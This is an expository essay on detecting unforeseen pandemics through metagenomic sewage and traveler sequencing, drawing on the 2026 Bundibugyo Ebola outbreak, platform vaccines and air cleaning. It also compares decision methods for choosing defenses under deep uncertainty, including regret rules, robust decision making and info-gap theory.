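In mid-April 2026, health officials in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of Congo began to suspect an Ebola outbreak. According to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026), a laboratory tested the first samples on April 30 and found no Ebola. More samples came back negative two weeks later. But the laboratory's machine could not detect Bundibugyo, a rare species of the virus. A better-equipped laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on May 14, when officials had already recorded 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths, as Gale and Kavanagh report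 in *Rare Ebola virus strain with no approved vaccine kills dozens in Congo*.

Bundibugyo was a foreseeable hazard, because it had caused outbreaks in 2007 and 2012. The local test missed it because the test could detect only targets chosen in advance. Most such tests use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to searching a document for a particular word. PCR is cheap, fast and sensitive, so it remains the best way to track a disease that people already know they have.

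The alternative is metagenomic sequencing, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample and working out afterwards what it came from.

### Reading everything in a sample

Sewage is the most common source of samples, because one sample from a treatment plant covers everyone upstream, including people who feel well or never see a doctor. A laboratory extracts the genetic material, and a sequencing machine records the order of the chemical letters in billions of short fragments. Software then compares these recorded sequences, called reads, with databases of known organisms.

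Very few of the reads come from viruses that infect people. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* explains that most genetic material in sewage belongs to bacteria, and that most of the viruses there infect bacteria. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found that untargeted sequencing was not sensitive enough to track strains of human viruses. Results improved with hybrid capture, which uses chemical probes to pull out fragments that resemble chosen viruses. The company Biobot Analytics used hybrid capture with a panel of more than 3,000 viruses during the 2026 football World Cup. A panel that size would easily have covered Bundibugyo's relatives, but it can still miss a virus that doesn't resemble any on the panel.

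Laboratories can work without a list of pathogens to look for if they sequence more fragments. To work out how many they need, researchers measure the share of reads that came from a known virus at a time when health statistics showed how many people had it. They scale that share to what they would expect if 1 percent of people were infected, then calculate how much sequencing they need. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes the method.

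Suppose that a new virus accounts for 1 read in 100 million when 1 percent of people are infected, and that its share rises in proportion to infections. A sample of a billion reads would then contain about 10 from the virus. When only 0.01 percent are infected, the same sample would contain 0.1 on average, so about nine samples in ten would contain none. The laboratory would need 100 billion reads to expect 10 from the virus at that stage.

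If infections double every 4 days, a hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, or 27 days. Detecting the virus at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent therefore gains about 27 days but, in this example, requires 100 times as much sequencing. Each doubling of sequencing gains another 4 days.

The largest untargeted program in the United States is CASPER, a network of laboratories that sequence municipal sewage. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents results from 1,206 samples taken at 27 sites over two years. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that helps run the network, reports that CASPER has published 1.3 trillion reads. If the two figures cover the same samples, that is about a billion reads per sample.

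CASPER has detected measles from a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio says this does not yet measure the network's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many other cases it missed. Lungfish (2026), a group that also sequences sewage, found measles in two states before health authorities had any reported cases. But sequencing is slow. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days from sample to notification, during which a virus that doubles every four days would more than triple. SecureBio thinks five days is within reach, and three with heavy investment.

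Choosing a better sample can help as much as sequencing more of a poor one. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, notes that detection can depend less on whom the sample covers than on how much other microbes obscure the virus. In preliminary results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads in aircraft sewage than in city sewage. SecureBio has also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston, and these contain far less unrelated material than sewage.

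Travelers are useful to sample because they can carry a disease from places that do little testing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected samples from more than a million volunteers arriving at airports. The program reported a new influenza variant seven days before anyone else published a sequence, according to dpa-AFX's *1 Mln Air Travelers Participate In CDC Biosurveillance Program* (2026). Airport air is another possible source of samples. O’Connor (2026) found in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* that influenza in the air closely followed national case data. But the virus that causes Covid-19 was in 98 percent of the air samples, and its levels did not significantly match those from other methods.

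### Telling an outbreak from noise

The easiest thing to look for in sequencing reads is a match with a known pathogen or one of its relatives. The Covid-19 virus shares about 80 percent of its genome with the SARS virus of 2002, so software could have recognized its family even though the virus was new.

A virus with no known relatives might still be noticeable from its growth. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed monitoring sewage and waterways around the world for any sequence that was increasing exponentially, including those unknown to science. If a virus doubles every 4 days, its reads should rise about 3.4-fold each week, from an average of 1 in the first week to about 3, 11 and 38 in the next three. Harmless microbes may also fluctuate, but few would keep growing exponentially for long at several sites. However, waiting three weeks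 to see this pattern would use up most of the 27 days gained by detecting the virus early.

It might be faster to look for sequences that seem out of place. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes an AI model trained on genetic material from sewage. The model assigns a high error score to sequences unlike those it has seen. In an early test with 5,000 sequences from each source, the scores clearly separated ordinary sewage from mouse DNA, human DNA and random letters. That is much easier than picking out one new human virus among thousands of unfamiliar but harmless ones.

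Someone must check every signal. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026), the company's own account, reports that Biobot sequenced 579 samples during the World Cup from sites serving about 14 million people and found rubella at one of them. The amount of virus stayed flat, whereas an outbreak would have grown or faded, and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. A facility in the area that made rubella products was probably the source, but Biobot could not confirm this because nobody had validated a PCR test for rubella in sewage.

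Even targeted tests give a fair number of false alarms. Larsen (2024), in *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance*, compared weekly sewage tests at a New York school with its Covid-19 cases. Between 59 and 78 percent of positive results were followed by a case within a week, depending on the amount of virus in the sample, so 22 to 41 percent were false alarms. Covid-19 was common at the time, and the share of false alarms is much higher for a rare disease.

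Suppose that 100 sites each send one sample a week and that a harmless sample sets off an alarm 1 time in 1,000. This gives about 5 false alarms a year, or about 100 over 20 years, a period that might contain one new pandemic. A second test that wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 100 would reduce the 20-year total to about one, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. They would not be if both tests used the same contaminated sample.

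Checking alarms requires experts, and there are few of them. SecureBio now uses AI models for the first review of suspicious reads, which has cut the amount people must review by about 80 percent. Health departments then have to decide how to respond. Matus and Harrison say that Biobot told its partners about worrying detections within 12 hours on average, and that the departments asked how confident they should be in a faint signal and how to explain it to the public. Matus and Harrison think the response system now needs more investment than the sequencing does. If 0.01 percent of people in a city of a million were infected, there would be only 100 cases, and officials would have to consider expensive measures before most doctors had seen one.

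### The systems at the end of 2026

The Nucleic Acid Observatory began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is now SecureBio Detection, part of the nonprofit SecureBio. *Building an Early Warning System for Pandemics* (Kaufman, 2026), a talk published in November 2026, describes its growth from a concept to a running system. Private donors have paid for much of this work. Its 2025 update reports a grant from Open Philanthropy that included $3.03 million to expand sequencing to three large runs a week.

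This is still a long way from the worldwide network proposed in 2021. Grimm, in *Policy*, describes a model of a much larger US system costing $52 million a year. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a sewage monitoring system like the CDC's could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per American, or about $500 billion in total, in the first year of a pandemic like Covid-19. A sequencing network would have a different yield, but if it brought a hundredth of that benefit, one such pandemic per century would roughly cover its cost.

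The CDC's existing system mostly looks for known viruses. The federal government spent more than $500 million on it between 2021 and 2024, and the funding was due to run out in September 2025. Some local programs had already lost federal money. KPBS's *San Diego County begins in-house testing of wastewater for illness trends* (2026) reports that funding for a regional partnership ended in April 2025 and that the county later took over the testing, beginning with Covid-19, influenza and one other virus. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* reports that an expert panel convened by the US Government Accountability Office found that no central authority directs surveillance across federal agencies.

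The UK Health Security Agency, which monitors sewage from about 25 million people in England, is expanding its program. In September 2026, it announced £3 million over two years for PRISM, a system that tests one sample for many pathogens. According to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026), the main tests show only whether a listed virus is present, not whether it is increasing. The agency is developing untargeted sequencing alongside them and will compare the results with other methods before wider use. Dozens of countries now do some sewage monitoring, according to Barron's *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity*.

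Most of these systems depend on sewers and nearby laboratories. The 2026 Ebola outbreak began around Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town with one large hospital and very poor road access. An untargeted sequencing network might first detect a disease from a place like that at an airport.

### Vaccines from a template

After detecting a new virus, people need a way to respond that does not require years of study. A platform vaccine uses the same carrier and much the same manufacturing process for every disease, and its makers change only the genetic instructions for the part of the virus that the immune system should recognize. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines and vaccines that use a harmless virus as the carrier both work this way.

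Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed cutting that interval to 100 days. Governments and companies adopted the goal as the 100 Days Mission and extended it to tests and treatments.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak tests how close they are. Știrile ProTV's *Focarul de Ebola din Congo și Uganda* (2026) reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on May 17. The University of Oxford adapted its Covid-19 vaccine to Bundibugyo Ebola, and Reuters' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* reports that the Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses within two weeks. Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* quotes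 an Oxford scientist as saying that the vaccine went from concept to clinic in eight weeks.

By August 26, day 101, no vaccine designed for Bundibugyo had reached the affected population, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases. WHO's count had risen to 8,728 by October 6. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) announced that the Oxford vaccine entered its first test of effectiveness on November 30, day 197. By then there were more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

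So the platform did what its supporters had promised, and most of the delay came after the doses existed, during safety trials, approvals and preparations in a region with armed groups. Trials can begin much faster if a vaccine already exists. Uganda already had doses of one against another species, Sudan ebolavirus, so it began testing them four days after declaring an outbreak in January 2025. But that defense relied on prediction, because someone had to choose the virus years before.

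The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas" and that systems for rapid activation were under-tested. Some rehearsals have taken place, such as the WHO's Exercise Polaris in April 2025, in which 15 countries spent two days responding to an imaginary virus. Such exercises can show whether officials share information, but not how quickly a factory can switch to a new vaccine.

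Money for this work fell sharply in 2025. The secretariat's report lists cuts by the United States, Britain, Germany and France, and the closure of two US programs that were developing better Covid-19 vaccines and new antiviral drugs. In August, the US health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections such as Covid-19 and influenza. They do prevent infection only briefly, but there is strong evidence that they reduced severe illness and death. Abandoning them also gives up one of the fastest vaccine platforms.

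Other funders still support mRNA vaccines. CEPI is paying for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo, which was due to join the same trial as Oxford's. The US State Department is one of that program's backers. The Moderna and Oxford vaccines use different carriers, so each can serve as a backup for the other.

### Slowing the spread until a vaccine arrives

Ebola spreads fairly slowly, mainly through bodily fluids. Cases rose roughly 50-fold in 197 days, from 246 suspected to 12,100 confirmed. That is fewer than six doublings, so a vaccine could still prevent many deaths. An airborne virus that doubled every 4 days would double 25 times in 100 days, a 34-million-fold increase. Starting from 0.01 percent of people, it would need only about 13 doublings, or 53 days, to reach everyone. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune, but most infections would still come before day 100.

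A vaccine made in 100 days is therefore useful against such a virus only if something else slows the spread. To estimate how much the spread must slow, suppose that people pass on the virus five days after catching it, so that a 4-day doubling time means each person infects about 2.4 others. Suppose also that the aim is to keep infections below 10 percent of the population for 100 days after detection.

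| Share infected at detection | Days until unchecked growth reaches everyone | Doubling time needed | Cut in transmission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 27 | 30 days | 53 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 40 | 15 days | 47 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 53 | 10 days | 41 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 66 | 7.5 days | 33 percent |

Earlier detection reduces the necessary cut in transmission, though the cut remains large, and a slower vaccine increases it somewhat. Starting from 0.01 percent, the necessary cut rises from 41 to 50 percent if the vaccine takes 197 days, and to 53 percent if it takes 326. A cut of more than 58 percent would make the epidemic shrink without any vaccine, because each infected person would infect fewer than one other on average. These figures optimistically assume that the measures begin on the day of detection.

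Lockdowns can cut transmission this much, but they do great harm. Physical barriers might achieve some of the same effect while people carry on working. A respirator, a tight-fitting mask that filters the air, works on particles from any source. The common N95 type stops at least 95 percent of the small particles used to test it. Because air leaks in around the edges, US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted one reduces the particles the wearer breathes in by only 90 percent. If respirators cut the wearer's risk by the same amount, people would need to wear them in settings that account for about 45 percent of transmission to reach the 41 percent reduction in the table. That might be possible in hospitals, shops, trains and workplaces, but it would be much harder at home, where people eat and sleep together.

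Cleaning the air requires less cooperation. In a well-mixed room, the amount of airborne virus is inversely proportional to the total rate of removal. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding filters equivalent to four air changes an hour reduces the virus to a third (2/6), and reducing it to a tenth would take filters equivalent to 18 (2/20). This calculation leaves out virus that settles or dies by itself, and cleaning the room's air does little for two people talking face to face.

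Far-ultraviolet light may be able to clean indoor air very quickly. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, it damages microbes but hardly penetrates the dead outer layer of human skin. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Far-ultraviolet lamps reduced the airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent, equivalent to 184 more air changes an hour. There is much less evidence on how much the lamps reduce infections in ordinary buildings. They also produce some ozone, so rooms need ventilation, and researchers are still studying the effects of long exposure to the light.

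Air cleaning that is already running when a virus arrives also gives people more time to detect it. With the same assumptions as before, a 35 percent cut in transmission would lengthen the doubling time from 4 to 8 days. Infections would then take 53 days to rise from 0.01 to 1 percent, instead of 27. Building owners would benefit even in years without a pandemic, because cleaner air should reduce colds and influenza.

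These barriers still depend on the disease spreading through the air. They would have done little against Ebola, which calls for gloves, isolation and safe burials, or against a disease carried by water or mosquitoes. They are less specific than the UK's influenza plan because they require a guess about how the disease spreads, not which virus causes it.

### Harm that is too fast, too slow or disguised

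Early detection does not help if the damage is done before anyone can respond. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for hours. European grid operators found that rising voltage had made generators disconnect one after another, which pushed the voltage higher. Automatic switches disconnected customers as designed, but the grid collapsed in less than a minute. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise voltage, so the response was suited to a different kind of failure. A large asteroid that nobody had seen coming would leave even less time.

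Slow harm can go unnoticed. HIV spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981, because infected people usually stay well for years. Searching sewage for exponential growth might also miss a slow-spreading virus. Infections that double once a year rise by only about 1.3 percent a week, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the samples.

Better measurements can reveal some hidden changes sooner. Biobot Analytics' *Findings from Biobot's Nationwide Wastewater Monitoring Program for Prescription and High-Risk Substances* (2026) reports that sewage from 76 places showed a fall in fentanyl use in February 2024, 15 months before official overdose figures confirmed it. But the program measured only six drugs chosen in advance, so it would not have detected a new one.

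An opponent can also attack the detector. Stuxnet, a computer program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The operators' instruments should have revealed almost any fault, but all the readings passed through computers that Stuxnet had infected. A separate gauge on the machines, or a technician listening to them, would have been harder to fool. Sequencing networks also need a check that does not pass through their own laboratories, such as doctors who can report an unusual illness and be taken seriously.

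## Choosing defenses without trustworthy probabilities

Sequencing networks, grain stores, vaccine factories and refuges compete for the same money. Planners usually compare such measures by multiplying the harm each would prevent by the chance that people will need it. For a hazard nobody has listed, that chance is a guess, and even careful guesses can differ by a factor of more than 30, as Ord's does from Pamlin and Armstrong's.

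Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Most methods for making such decisions are designed to find a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

### Rules that disagree

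Suppose a government has listed two hazards, A and B, and must choose among three defenses. Targeted defense works mainly against hazard A. General defense, such as stored food and spare hospital beds, gives moderate protection against everything. The third option combines the two. The table shows the loss in each of four futures on a scale from 0 to 100, including the cost of the defense.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Unlisted hazard | No disaster | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss |
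|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | 10 | 80 | 90 | 5 | 90 | 40 | 18.25 |
| **General** | 45 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 50 | 35 | 28.75 |
| **Mix** | 25 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 15 | 22 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the government gives the four futures probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.55, targeted defense has the lowest expected loss. Maximin ignores the probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case, which is general defense, with a loss of at most 50.

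Regret is how much worse the chosen option does than the best option for the future that occurred. If hazard A strikes, for example, general defense loses 45 and targeted defense loses only 10, so a government that chose general defense has a regret of 45 − 10 = 35. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the mix.

The rules therefore lead to three different choices of defense from the same table. The choice that maximizes expected value also depends on the weights. If the government moves weight from "no disaster" to the unlisted hazard, the mix becomes better than targeted defense once the unlisted hazard's weight reaches about 0.16, and general defense becomes best only above 0.50. The first threshold is about three times the original guess of 0.05, which would be a small error for a guess of this kind.

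Maximin and minimax regret avoid the weights but have other faults. If the unlisted hazard killed everyone whatever the government did, all three options would have a worst loss of 100, and maximin could not choose among them even though they differ greatly against A and B. Minimax regret can change its answer when someone adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose a contractor offers a defense aimed only at hazard B, and this defense loses 80, 5, 90 and 5 in the four futures. Its largest regret is 70, so the government would reject it. But adding it raises the regret of the mix under hazard B from 15 to 55, so general defense, whose largest regret is 40, becomes the choice.

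Giving every future the same weight doesn't identify a best defense either, because general defense and the mix would tie with an average loss of 38.75. If the government split "no disaster" into a boom and a recession, with the same losses in each, the mix would have the lowest average loss.

The losses in such a table are also partly value judgments, since someone had to decide how bad each outcome is. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that researchers on existential risk often build contested values into their definitions, for instance by defining a catastrophe as the loss of a large share of "expected value." They note that a proposal for worldwide surveillance to prevent catastrophe will appeal to some people and horrify others. They want a wider public to judge which risks are worth taking. That would make the values assigned to losses more legitimate, but it would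 not reveal how likely the unlisted hazard is.

### When the tail decides the answer

Expected value has a further problem when the worst outcomes are extremely bad and their probabilities are poorly known. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem, on how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future.

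The theorem assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and that its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. It also assumes that because people have limited data about the climate, they must give extreme outcomes a "fat tail," meaning probabilities that fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Under these assumptions, the expected value of the extra unit is infinite.

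A simplified example shows why. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, and let an extra unit be worth 1/c². Suppose the chance of ending up below c is 0.01 × c, so there is 1 chance in 1,000 of falling below 10 percent and 1 in 10,000 of falling below 1 percent. To get the expected value, we add up the contributions from each range of outcomes:

| Future consumption, as a share of today's | Contribution to the expected value |
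|---|---|
| 10 to 100 percent | 0.09 |
| 1 to 10 percent | 0.9 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 9 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 percent | 90 |

Each range is ten times less likely than the one before, but an extra unit is worth a hundred times more there, so the total has no limit. If the chance of ending up below c were instead 0.01 × c³, each range would contribute less than the one before, and the total would be only 0.03. No one could tell the two curves apart from experience, because nobody has observed outcomes that bad.

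Weitzman thought the calculation needed a lower limit on consumption, and that the answer would depend heavily on that limit. In the example, a limit of 1 percent gives a total of about 1, and a limit of 0.1 percent gives about 10. He did not conclude that people should spend everything on the climate.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only when tails are very fat and people are strongly averse to risk. He also doubted that the value of consumption rises without limit, since people would then pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and they don't. The economist Robert Pindyck argued that once this value has a ceiling, a fat tail no longer gives an infinite answer, and that a thin tail can justify equally strict policies if the damage is bad enough. Ian Martin and Pindyck later pointed out that governments cannot judge several catastrophes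 one at a time, because paying a large sum to avert one leaves people poorer when they consider the next.

These replies remove the infinity, but a planner who compares defenses against extinction by expected value still has to choose a ceiling on losses and the shape of the tail. These choices may affect the result more than anything known about the defenses. Without a ceiling, every defense that helped even slightly in the tail would have infinite value, so the calculation could not rank them.

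### How much precaution to buy

The precautionary principle, in its common form, holds that people should guard against a serious harm even before they have proof it will happen. It suits hazards without reliable probabilities, but it gives little guidance on when to stop adding precautions.

*The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) examines this problem for existential risks. Decision-makers always lack some knowledge, so they must decide whether to act anyway or wait and learn more, and how much to spend on learning. Munthe's "price of precaution" combines direct spending, the risks that precautions create, and the benefits people give up while they wait. With an ordinary risk, deciding eventually matters more than becoming surer. When the possible harm is the end of humanity, that point never seems to arrive, so each such risk would draw in all available resources, like a black hole.

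Munthe compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because even a small chance of eternal torment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered that the evidence for existential risks is much better than the evidence for any particular hell, and that researchers ask only for modest study of the risks. Munthe replies that any cutoff for evidence is arbitrary without a reason for setting it there. He adds that if the harm is as large as researchers claim, they also need to justify asking for so little.

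Munthe offers two ways out. One relies on already having a "good enough" option. If doctors have a decent treatment for a disease, they can wait a long time for evidence about a new drug, but if patients have nothing, waiting is worse. Munthe argues that the standard for "good enough" has to be absolute, because if it depended only on what is at stake in a particular decision, extinction would again outweigh everything else. For example, he thinks people should not give up clean drinking water or working antibiotics to fund a possible migration to other stars. He admits that nobody has yet worked out such a standard.

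His other suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to set limits in advance. People hesitate to begin vague, endless projects, and once they begin, they keep finding reasons to extend them. A government might therefore commit a fixed sum for ten years to defenses against unlisted hazards and set a date for deciding whether to continue. The limit can be somewhat arbitrary as long as it is reasonably well placed.

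A fixed budget prevents endless spending, and governments can adopt one without agreeing on a theory. But it could easily be far too small, and the argument for it provides no way to tell. It also doesn't determine which defenses to buy.

### Robust decision making

Analysts can compare defenses without agreeing on probabilities by testing each one against a great many possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed this approach, called robust decision making, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts using it start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it fails, whereas the usual practice is to try to agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan.

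Consider a health department that plans to rely on getting a vaccine within 100 days of detecting an epidemic.

1. **Propose.** The department states its goal, say keeping infections below 10 percent of the population until the vaccine arrives. It also lists its options and the things it doesn't know, such as how fast the virus will spread and how early anyone will notice it.
2. **Run many futures.** A computer simulates the plan in thousands of epidemics with different combinations of these unknowns.
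3. **Find where the plan fails.** Software searches the results for a simple description of the failures. By the arithmetic of doubling times, one would be that infections double faster than every 10 days and nobody detects the virus until at least 0.01 percent of people have it.
4. **Revise.** The department adds a measure for those cases, such as air filters that are already running, and tests the new plan. It repeats the process until the remaining failures seem tolerable or too expensive to fix.

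People who disagree about how likely fast-spreading viruses are can still agree that the first plan fails against them. They need to consider probabilities only afterward, when they argue about whether the filters are worth the money.

Analysts often prefer a plan that keeps regret below some threshold in as many futures as possible. In the loss table, the mix keeps regret under 20 in all four futures, general defense in three and targeted defense in two. This rule gives less weight to the single worst case than maximin does, but the count depends on how many versions of each future the analysts include.

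Lempert and David Robalino used an early form of the method to study whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidize low-carbon technology. Their computer model simulated many producers, who chose energy technologies partly by learning from one another. It had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each technology and the damage from climate change. They required the model to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, which ruled out many combinations of inputs. A search then selected 1,611 futures that were as different from one another as possible. All of these futures matched the past, but their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by as much as a factor of ten.

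They compared four policies by regret in each future, measured in lost economic output. Doing nothing and using subsidies alone consistently did worse than a tax alone or a tax with subsidies. The tax alone was best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, and the combination was best otherwise. The combination was more robust because its regret was fairly small in the futures where it was the wrong choice, while the tax alone had fairly large regret where it was wrong. People could reach this conclusion without agreeing on how serious climate change would be.

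Lempert and Robalino had looked closely at only six of the 30 inputs in their main analysis, so they had a computer search the others for a plausible future that would overturn the result. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found none. This is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on a few convenient assumptions within the model, but it does not show what would happen in a real economy. Researchers have done only a few studies of whether the method leads people to better decisions.

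### Info-gap theory and its critics

Robust decision making needs a model that can simulate many futures, but info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, needs only an estimate and a requirement that the result must meet. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, contrasts it with worst-case analysis, or maximin. A planner using maximin asks how bad the worst case is, and so must be able to say what it could be. A planner using info-gap asks how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

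In the usual notation, d is a decision, ũ is the estimate, and U(α, ũ) is the set of all possibilities within a distance α of the estimate. If r(d, u) is how well the decision performs when the truth is u, and r_c is the lowest acceptable performance, the robustness of d is

α*(d) = the largest α for which r(d, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(α, ũ)

The planner chooses the decision with the largest α*.

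The government with the loss table can start from its estimated weights and let α be the amount of weight that might be on the wrong futures. For each defense, the most damaging error moves weight from the future with the smallest loss, "no disaster," to the future with the largest. For targeted defense, this raises the expected loss from 18.25 to 18.25 + 85α. If the government can accept an expected loss of up to 30, targeted defense remains acceptable for α up to (30 − 18.25)/85, or about 0.14.

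| Highest acceptable expected loss | Targeted | General | Mix | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | Fails at the estimate | 0.06 | Targeted |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 | Mix |
| 43 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.42 | Mix |
| 47 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.50 | General |

The choice depends on how much loss the government can accept. Ben-Haim regards this as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty. People who can accept a modest result can protect themselves against errors in their estimate, but those who need an excellent result must trust the estimate.

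Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, has campaigned against the theory since 2006. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, argues that it measures robustness only near the estimate, which is useless when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, adds that engineers and mathematicians have long used the same measure, called the "radius of stability," to study small disturbances. He also argues that the theory is a form of maximin restricted to the area around the estimate, and that under deep uncertainty there is no reason to expect the truth to lie there.

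In the loss table, with a limit of 43 on expected loss, info-gap analysis favors the mix because the mix tolerates a slightly larger error in the estimated weights for the four futures than general defense does. But if we count every possible set of weights equally, which is also an assumption, general defense keeps the expected loss within the limit in about 70 percent of them, and the mix in only 64 percent. The mix is therefore more robust near the estimate but less robust over the whole range.

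Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis starts from an estimate but also considers values far from it. It measures how wrong the estimate can be before a decision becomes unacceptable. If a decision tolerates enormous errors, people can be confident in it over a wide range, but the analyst still has to judge whether the robustness is large enough. He also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities, and cites evidence that foraging animals choose robust options.

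Ben-Haim's defense works best when the estimate contains some real information, as an engineer's estimate of the load on a bridge does. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), similarly says that much depends on whether the best estimate is reasonable. The estimate is worst for an unlisted hazard, because a planner who had never thought of the hazard would have no column for it, and allowing for errors in the other weights, however large, would not bring it into the calculation.

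### Plans with decision points

The methods described so far assume the government chooses once. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to plan a sequence of choices. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals, called its tipping point. They then draw a subway-style map of the measures that could replace it, and choose signals to monitor so they know when to switch.

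Suppose a coastal city has a sea wall that can cope with 30 centimeters of sea-level rise. It could raise the wall to cope with 80 centimeters, or build a barrier across the bay to cope with 2 meters. The existing wall will last 60 years if the sea rises 5 millimeters a year, but only 20 if it rises 15 millimeters a year.

The city can raise the wall now and leave the barrier for later, provided that it decides in time. If the barrier takes 20 years to build, the sea could rise another 30 centimeters during construction at the faster rate. The city should therefore start building when the rise reaches 50 centimeters, which would happen after about 33 years at the faster rate and 100 years at the slower one. It doesn't have to forecast the rate, but it must keep the land for the barrier clear and continue measuring sea level.

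Regional flood managers in New Zealand had asked for better ways to make decisions under changing conditions. Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe how a game introduced the managers to the method, which they then used to develop a long-term plan that could accommodate changes in how often floods occur.

Sea level suits this method because it changes slowly and people can measure it. A government might have only weeks, not decades, to respond to a new virus, and nobody knows what to measure for a hazard that nobody has imagined. Planners could watch for general signs of trouble, such as an unexplained rise in deaths, but a response that takes 20 years to build would rarely arrive in time. The practice of keeping options open still carries over. A country that keeps a factory able to switch products has more choices when something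 unexpected happens, whether or not anyone planned the switch.

### Halving the chance of extinction

A government also has to divide money among prevention, response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a formula for the probability p that a particular hazard causes human extinction:

p = c · g · e

Here c, g and e are the chances that the hazard gets past prevention, response and resilience, each estimated as if the earlier layers had failed.

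If c is 0.2, g is 0.1 and e is 0.05, then p is 0.001. Halving any one of the three halves p. Equal absolute cuts have very different effects, since cutting 0.04 from c lowers p to 0.0008, while cutting 0.04 from e lowers it to 0.0002. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor the available money can halve the most times. For large asteroids, they would spend on deflection and on securing food, because g would be close to 1 after an impact and nobody could do much to lower it.

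Since each halving in a layer usually costs more than the last, a large budget should cover all three layers. Suppose the first halving costs 1 unit for prevention, 2 for response and 3 for resilience, and each later halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. With 8 units, a government that spent only on prevention could halve c three times, for 7 units, and cut p to an eighth. If it halved c twice and g and e once each, it would spend all 8 and cut p to a sixteenth. A government with only 1 unit should spend it on prevention. The square-root rule spreads money among listed hazards for a similar reason, whereas this rule spreads it among the layers of defense against one hazard.

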